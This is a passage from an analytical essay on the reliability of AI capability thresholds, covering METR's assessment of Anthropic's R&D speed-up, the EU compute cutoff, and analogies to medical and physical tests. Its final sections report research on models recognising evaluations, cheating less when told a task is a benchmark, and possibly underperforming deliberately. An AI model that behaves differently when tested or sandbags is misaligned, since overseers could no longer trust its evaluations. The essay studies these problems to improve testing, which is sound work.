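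Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The result is inconclusive because the range of plausible estimates extends above the threshold. The public version omitted the possibility that the factor was above 2.

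Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The true value could therefore be above or below 2. The card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of about 1.7.

On 5 November METR published two reports on its work with Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold at the time. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

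METR didn't conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. An estimate of 1.97 can't show whether it had, because it is only 1.5% below the cutoff and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. If its relative error were about as large as METR later gave for its own estimate, and nothing else were known, the chance of a true value of 2 or more would be a little under 50%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would reduce that chance, but probably not enough for a cautious developer to rule out having crossed the threshold.

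### How METR arrived at 1.9

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's own estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data, staff surveys and measures of computing power, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

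Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before.

METR estimates the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A speed-up of 1.9 would mean, to use invented figures, that the index rose by 10 points a year before that month and 19 points a year afterwards. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

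Brinsa notes that the interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models used in the calculation. It also doesn't account for the choice of scale. Combining easy and hard benchmarks into one index requires an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

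The scale matters because "twice the progress" makes sense only if a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the index. Suppose a model goes from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 129 in the next. If points above 110 are only half as hard to gain as those below, the second year's 19 points equal 9.5 of the first year's, and progress hasn't accelerated. The speed-up is a method-defined property, like a flash point, but Anthropic defines a doubling without specifying an index.

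Even if the scale is right, 1.9 is too close to 2 for a confident verdict. If nothing else is known, METR's interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is 2 or more. A guard band that limits misses to 5% would lower the threshold for action to about 1.5, so a developer using it would have acted on the September estimate, which was at least 1.5.

From all the evidence they had seen, most of METR's researchers also concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Their colleague Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, went further. After reading METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy, she thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her view is compatible with the view that it hadn't in July, because the estimate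 of 1.9 uses models that finished training later.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could point out where the removals mattered, but acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

### A jump or a steeper trend

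Public models alone provide weaker evidence for a lasting acceleration. Thezvi grants that someone looking only at those models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. In the invented example, an index that rises by 10 points a year but jumps once by an extra 9 would also gain 19 points in the year of the jump. The speed-up would be 1.9 that year and 1 the next.

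METR could also include Anthropic's unreleased models. Three recent ones, which METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These models continued the faster trend, which made a single jump less plausible as an explanation. METR said its 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because of the new data. It could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to each one.

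A test that uses only released models would therefore have given a lower reading, and given it later, because outsiders cannot measure a model until it is released. The internal models are the right ones to use for this threshold, because Anthropic's researchers work with them and the risk comes from using them to build the next generation.

The choice of baseline could move the estimate the other way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with competitors after falling behind. A company that is behind may grow faster by learning from what others have already done, but it loses that advantage once it catches up.

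Under the policy, Anthropic must also compare its pace with the fastest extended progress it made without much help from AI, which partly guards against a slow baseline. If the index rose by 10 points a year on average before October 2025 and by 12 in the best extended period, a later rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best. METR's figure of 1.9 uses the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, so it isn't a direct test of the policy's criterion.

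### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but its compute growth hadn't sped up to match. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. METR judged that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The 80% is a subjective estimate with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure.

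If AI caused 80% of the excess over the earlier rate, simple arithmetic gives the factor that AI alone would have produced:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72, or about 1.7.

METR didn't publish this figure. Whether it matters depends on the wording of the threshold. If the total pace has to double and AI has to account for a substantial part of that, the relevant number is 1.9, and AI's share of 80% is more than enough. If AI alone has to double the pace, as the phrase from April suggests, the relevant number is 1.7. With AI's share at 80%, the total speed-up would then have to reach 2.25 to meet the threshold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also includes 2.25, so the result isn't a clear fail even under the stricter wording.

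The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute with confidence, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR had internal figures on several of these inputs, but outsiders can't decide between the two accounts from the published evidence.

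### Staff polls and lines of code

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers than the benchmark index. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive in October, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual productivity isn't the same as the company's pace.

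METR had raised similar objections in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models couldn't automate research (METR, 2026). The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

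People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. They had little experience with the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff, so the same error is unlikely here, but an overestimate is still plausible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to an earlier survey, interprets a fourfold gain literally, as worth the same as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. It calls a gain that large very unlikely.

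Lines of code are a less subjective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, estimated what the figure implies for research.

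Kwa starts with a standard economic formula. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and code output has grown by a factor M, then research output per person grows by a factor

U = M^β.

This assumes AI helps only with code. With M = 8 and β = 50%, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The result hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the formula assumes. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

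Research also needs computing power, so the company's pace grows less than its researchers' output. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that, with compute held fixed, the pace grows as U^0.55, where U is the researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.83 then gives an overall speed-up of 1.77, and reaching 2 would take an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic's threshold of 2 applies only to the company's pace, so by this estimate a researcher uplift of 2.83 does not meet it.

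The verdict also depends on β, which Kwa took from the guesses of people he asked. The table applies his two formulas to other values of β.

| Time spent coding before AI | Researcher uplift | Overall speed-up | Cutoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.4 | below |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.8 | below |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.2 | above |

The speed-up reaches 2 if coding took up about 61% of researchers' time. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same job, a rough figure from METR's earlier experiment, Kwa's estimate of the researcher uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08, which gives an overall speed-up of only 1.4 to 1.5. If AI also made everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise to 3.22 and the overall speed-up to 1.9.

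If "12 times as productive" means what Greenblatt of Redwood Research would mean by it, his formula implies that the polls and the benchmark index can't both be right. An uplift of 12 would give an overall speed-up of nearly 4, above even the 3 that METR thought possible.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude does, using a measure called the R&D Automation Index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. This share doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If each piece of work had to wait for the one before, and Claude did its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as ever, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. But AI was involved to some degree in more than 90% of the work,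 and the index doesn't measure how much time that saved.

### Benchmarks and messy work

METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, such as writing a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. Its index could overstate progress on research tasks that are harder to specify and grade, such as choosing the next experiment.

Naam's objection from workplace data concerns the same weakness. He found that time horizons on benchmarks were 33 times as long as in real work at OpenAI. If that ratio were constant, both would double equally often, and an acceleration in one would appear in the other.

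Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would matter more. From June to October, OpenAI's time horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, the growth of its index could speed up by a factor of 1.9 while the work itself speeds up by less. But Naam's data come from other companies, and Google's cover only one period. To test Anthropic's threshold, he would need to know how fast Anthropic's models improved on real research before and after October 2025. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI's series, and Naam calls that irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace.

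### Anthropic's answer

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied to METR on the day of publication. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stood against its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

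Five days later Anthropic announced its conclusion in a document for investors, in which it had to describe its risks because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended filing of 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

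Anthropic said it did not base this determination on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

The verdict therefore depended on the words "or expect" in the policy. Anthropic didn't need a measured speed-up of 2, and it didn't publish one. There is a good reason to allow expectations, because a benchmark score for a new model reflects research from months before, and a developer who waits for the scores to show a doubling will find out late. It is also easier to defend a forecast of a speed-up above 2 than a claim to have measured one, since the present value is somewhere near 2 and there is no clear obstacle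 to further growth.

The drawback is that the wording Zinner quotes sets no time limit or required probability for "expect". It could apply to a developer that expects to double its pace next month or to one that expects to do so in three years. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't discuss them because of the redactions. Outsiders could at least examine an estimate of 1.9 and its interval, but they have no comparable figure for the forecast behind the final verdict.

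By 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing contained the verdict McCandlish had promised but not the analysis, and Anthropic wrote that further reports would follow. At this threshold, the company plans to record all critical AI development and to use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

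## Where the comparison with physical and medical tests holds and fails

One AI threshold closely resembles a weight limit for lorries. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

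### Counting a model's training operations

Someone still has to decide which operations count toward a model's training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate that total. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

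A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. For many large language models there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it.

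A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the cutoff. If the developer spent another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on work connected with the model, whether the presumption applies would depend on the purpose of that work.

| Use of the extra 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations | Do they count? | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
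|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic training data | yes | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| The same, with 90% of the data thrown away | yes, all of them | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Evaluating the finished model | no | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Training a larger model for this one to imitate | no | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | no |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. The Commission leaves out publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

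The guidelines count training operations in two ways. A separate cutoff of 10²³ operations helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and for a model without systemic risk they include only operations that directly update the parameters. The first model in the table has 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations by this narrower count and 1.05 × 10²⁵ by the wider one. Training compute is a physical quantity, but the number a developer compares with the legal threshold is partly method-defined, like a flash point.

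Developers may use any method they believe to be accurate to within 30% of the estimate, and that margin is wider than the gap between the two totals. A model estimated in good faith at 9.0 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. The guidelines have no guard band against this error. One would start at about 7.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁵ divided by 1.3). A developer whose estimate is below the cutoff only has to keep monitoring the total. The margin makes no difference to a model far above the cutoff, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade publication Digital Magazin, cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for that model.

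As of 27 July 2026, the law still set the cutoff at 10²⁵. An amendment that took effect that day postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the provisions on general-purpose models still apply as planned. The Commission has been able to fine developers under those provisions since 2 August 2026. It can also change the cutoff when technology makes it out of date.

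### Why compute isn't capability

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and before training, when there is no model to test. In a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the lawmakers call compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

A model can be trained with a lot of compute and still have little general ability. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that only transcribes speech. This is above the 10²³ cutoff, but the Commission wouldn't treat the model as general-purpose.

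The opposite error, in which a capable model falls below the compute cutoff, is more dangerous. A developer could train a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and then train a small one to imitate it (distillation). The small model may inherit much of the large one's ability, but the large model's training doesn't count towards the small model's total. Training methods also improve. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations would match one that had needed 2.4 × 10²⁵ two years earlier, but only the older one would be above the cutoff. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's risk, concludes that compute should set a floor and not a ceiling. High compute would be enough to put a model in a stricter class, but a model with low compute could still be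 placed in one.

EU law similarly uses training compute as a first check, as a doctor uses a cheap screening test before a better one. The Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact justify it. A model above the cutoff is presumed to be a systemic risk, and a developer who disputes this must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores. Good safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, and the developer remains under the extra duties while the Commission decides.

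The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time, so it doesn't fix a level of ability. The number in the law stays the same while the ability it is meant to indicate rises. The provider of the invented model with 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations would have a reasonable case today, since the model used little more than a quarter of the estimated compute of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

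### A stand-in for the real effect

Capability tests try to measure ability directly, which makes them less like weighing a lorry. Six apparent differences from physical and medical tests are differences of degree, although some are large. Passing a test for a dangerous ability is the bad outcome.

A test score matters because of what it predicts about work or harm outside the test, and the prediction can be wrong. Medicine has the same problem. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, in patients whose extra beats the drugs were known to suppress. Over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

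METR found a smaller gap of this kind for programming. In its *Notes*, a page of short research updates, it reports that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written solutions that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, a model that scored 70% would have produced acceptable work on only about 35% of the tasks, so it would pass a 50% cutoff based on the tests but fail one based on maintainers' approval. METR adds that more elicitation or human feedback could make the agents more useful than this result suggests.

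AI researchers often can't observe the outcome they care about, as the heart researchers could by counting deaths, and it isn't getting easier. METR had run randomised trials of whether AI speeds up programmers, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that method is now unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study, so the real speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. For biological weapons, nobody could ethically run a trial through to the outcome. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with reactor accidents, so they test pumps and valves separately and calculate how often several would fail together.

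If the harm requires the skill being tested, a low score can be informative even without an outcome study. A high score needs more support, because the harm may also depend on skills that nobody tested.

### Reference samples

Laboratories check flash-point apparatus with pure liquids such as n-decane, which flashes at about 53 °C in a common closed-cup test. If the apparatus gives 60 °C, the tester knows something is wrong with it. The reference value comes from many laboratories using the same method, so even a property defined by its test method can have a reference sample.

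METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating. Transformer compares the test to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. The scale's owner could check it with a known weight, but METR couldn't check its test the same way because no model had a known time horizon of 40 hours.

AI testers can still check part of their equipment by running a model with fixed, public parameters, such as Llama 3 405B, on a new harness and seeing whether it gets its usual score. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA in much the same way to check their interrogators. Testers can use a reference model to detect a broken harness, but they can't use it to locate a capability threshold unless somebody knows that the model is just able, for example, to "significantly help" a novice make a weapon.

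Psychiatrists have no reference sample for depression either. A common questionnaire, the PHQ-9, is scored from 0 to 27, and 10 or more suggests major depression. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) compared it with interviews by mental-health professionals and found that its sensitivity and specificity were both 88%. The interviews are also an imperfect standard. When pairs of clinicians interviewed the same patients in trials of the current American diagnostic manual, their agreement on major depression was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

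AI developers who rely on expert opinion are in the same position as the psychiatrists, and they too could measure how often two experts agree about the same model. Until they do, a judgment that a model outperforms its predecessor is more reliable than a judgment that it has reached a threshold defined in words.

### Effort that pushes the score one way

A better harness or a larger token budget usually raises a model's score, so the score is usually a lower bound on the model's capability. Lung-function tests are similar, because a half-hearted blow makes the lungs look weaker than they are. The technician therefore urges the patient to blow as hard and as long as possible, collects at least three good blows, and reports the largest. If the volumes are 3.0, 3.3 and 3.4 litres, the result is 3.4.

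The lung test has a stopping rule that AI tests lack. When the two largest volumes are within 0.15 litres of each other, the technician has good reason to think that the patient has reached the maximum. Agreement between runs of an AI model is much weaker evidence, because another harness might still give a much higher score. Users may also keep finding better harnesses after a model's release, whereas better ways of encouraging patients can't raise the physical limit of their lungs.

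The difference is large but one of degree, because both kinds of tester are trying to measure a maximum. It matters far more for a fail than for a pass. A developer who reports a fail should also report how much the last few improvements to the setup changed the score. If the latest improvement added eight points and the model is five points below the cutoff, the fail is provisional. This isn't necessary for a pass, since more effort would only have raised the score further.

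### Changes after the test

A flash-point certificate for a tank of diesel is no longer valid once somebody adds petrol. Regulators of physical products expect such changes and have rules for them. Aviation authorities, for example, approve an aircraft together with its equipment and require owners to get further approval for major modifications.

EU law has the beginnings of such a rule for AI. The European Commission regards a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through every later change by its developer. If the model poses a systemic risk, the developer has to keep assessing the risks throughout. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more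 than the cutoff for a whole new model.

Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of a model doesn't carry over to modified versions of it, because even small changes can matter. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. Connecting a model to a search engine or a laboratory robot needs no training compute at all.

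The company that runs a hosted model can see many of these changes and withdraw access. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, nobody has a list of the versions, and Toh and Jain think the most capable models shouldn't be downloadable. This is again a difference of degree, since sellers of chemicals can't track every bottle either. But copying a model costs far less than making more of a chemical.

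A fail applies only to the model as the developer tested it, with the tools used at the time. A pass usually stays valid longer, because new tools rarely take away an ability, though the developer may later add safeguards that make that ability harder to use.

### Leaked test questions

An applicant for a driving licence who has poor eyesight can pass the eye test by memorising the chart. Car makers could also prepare for the laboratory test of fuel consumption, and do so legally, because regulators published the exact pattern of speeds it used. Makers learnt to tune their cars and test procedures to the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new European cars produced 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 42% more in 2015.

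AI models can memorise test answers without anyone intending it, because developers collect training text from much of the internet. Suppose a model would get a share s of the questions right by its own ability, and it has memorised the answers to a random share q of them. Its score is then

q + (1 − q) × s.

With s = 60% and q = 30%, the score is 72%, which passes a 70% cutoff. A tester can estimate q by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If the model scores 72% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, q = (72 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 30%.

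Answers leak more often in AI evaluations than in eye tests, and leaks are harder to rule out, but the remedy for both is new test material. OpenAI took this approach when it built a test for Astra from recently disclosed flaws. Without leakage, a pass is more reliable than a fail. Leaked answers weaken a pass and slightly strengthen a fail, since the model failed despite any answers it had seen.

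In a test of dangerous knowledge, memorisation doesn't always make the result invalid. A model that has memorised how to carry out a step in making a weapon can give that information to a user, even if it couldn't have worked it out. Its pass is misleading only if the cutoff was meant to show that the model can solve new problems of the same kind.

### Many dimensions

A model can be excellent at programming and poor at reading scientific figures, so a single score may hide the ability that matters. Physical tests often involve several measurements too. A lorry can be within the limit for its total weight but over the limit for one axle, and an inspector will stop it for exceeding either limit. Under the United Nations labelling system, a liquid with a flash point below 23 °C belongs to category 1 or category 2 depending on its boiling point.

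Toh and Jain suggest a rule for AI like the lorry inspector's. They rate a system on four factors, which are its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people will use it, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest class on any factor determines how restricted access should be. Low classes on the other factors can't offset a high one, but each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of four independent tests wrongly puts 5% of systems in the stricter class, the rule wrongly puts about 19% there (1 − 0.95⁴).

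Doctors can also combine blood pressure, cholesterol, age and smoking into one estimate of a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. The weights come from studies that followed thousands of people. AI developers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate weights, so any formula that combined virology and hacking scores would depend on judgement.

Engineers also have a good idea of how an overloaded lorry damages a bridge, so they know which weights to limit. AI developers are less sure that they have identified every capability that could lead to a given harm. If a model passes a test of one such capability, that can be enough to justify safeguards, but a fail is reassuring only if the tests cover all of them.

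### A model that recognises the test

Some people have high blood pressure at the clinic but normal pressure at home, a condition called white-coat hypertension. Others have masked hypertension, in which the clinic reading is normal but the pressure is high during the rest of the day. Repeating the measurement at the same clinic may not reveal either condition, so doctors give the patient a portable cuff that takes readings through a normal day and night.

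AI models can also react to being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, matters more for alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, than for capability evaluations, which examine what it can do. In a METR study published on 16 November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. This doesn't prove that the models act differently, or that they can tell a capability test from real work. But a model that can recognise an alignment test could behave better during it than elsewhere.

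Recent system cards show the same trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's auditors found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. The post's main complaint is that the card doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

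A few experiments do measure a change in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. If the limit on cheating were 10%, that sentence would have turned a fail into a pass. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Anthropic used a more direct method on an earlier model, weakening one of its internal signals of being in a test, and saw a moderate rise in misaligned behaviour, according to a system card that Ivanov quotes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

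OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a gap in the other direction among models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still rank them. A conduct test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as a clinic reading does in white-coat hypertension, or better than it is, as a clinic reading does in masked hypertension, and a tester can't correct the score without knowing which.

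A model's behaviour in real use also depends on whether it classifies the situation as a test. A study by MATS and Apollo Research, two AI safety organisations, found that models could distinguish tests from real use almost as well as people, but overestimated how often they were being tested (The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*). A model that classified every situation as a test would behave the same in both settings, so its test results would be a good guide to its behaviour in real use, at least until it learnt to tell the difference.

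A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately score below its ability, but recognising the test doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that a model might underperform on its own or because people told it to, and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. thezvi worried about deliberate underperformance after GPT-6.2 Astra's scores dropped slightly on some biological tests. A small drop can also be due to chance, and the scores alone don't show which it was.

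Even if few models deliberately underperform, a fail can become much less reliable as evidence that a model is below the cutoff. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 30 are truly above the cutoff. The test passes 27 of those 30 and wrongly passes 7 of the other 70. In the second row of the table, a third of the 27 recognise the test and deliberately fail it.

| | Passes | Truly above, among passes | Fails | Truly above, among fails |
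|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model holds back | 34 | 27 (79%) | 66 | 3 (5%) |
| Nine models hold back | 25 | 18 (72%) | 75 | 12 (16%) |

The chance that a failing model is really above the cutoff more than triples, while a pass is almost as informative as before. Repeating the test doesn't help if the same models recognise it every time.

Physical objects can also be built to detect tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that switched on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

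Patients also change their behaviour for a test. Cramer, Scheyer and Mattson (1990) recorded electronically when people with epilepsy took their pills. They took 88% of their doses in the five days before a clinic visit, but only 67% a month after it. A blood test at the visit would have overstated how reliably they usually took their medicine.

Evaluation awareness has no equivalent in tests on a liquid or a lorry, which can't respond to the purpose of the measurement. It differs in degree from what happens in tests on people, since patients can guess what a doctor wants to see and act on it. White-coat hypertension is a weaker parallel than missed pills, because a patient doesn't choose to have a high reading. Volkswagen's software was simpler than an AI model in one respect, because its engineers knew what it did, whereas an AI developer has to find out by experiment what its model recognises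 and how it reacts.

In AI evaluations, unlike blood pressure or car exhaust tests, the general ability that developers are trying to measure also helps a model detect inconsistencies in the test. The error is therefore likely to grow as models approach the thresholds that matter most, and newer models may detect that a test is artificial when older ones did not.

Testers can respond as doctors do, by taking measurements from ordinary life. Anthropic has built tests from real internal transcripts. OpenAI takes real conversations between users and an older model and has the new model answer instead. Transformer reports that, in tests of this second kind, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

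The method also covers only the situations that users have already brought to a model. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that many different models would behave identically in a given test and differently elsewhere. Realistic conversations reduce uncertainty about how a model behaves in everyday use. They help little with a capability threshold, because ordinary users seldom ask for help with a weapon, and a developer can't wait to see what happens when somebody does.
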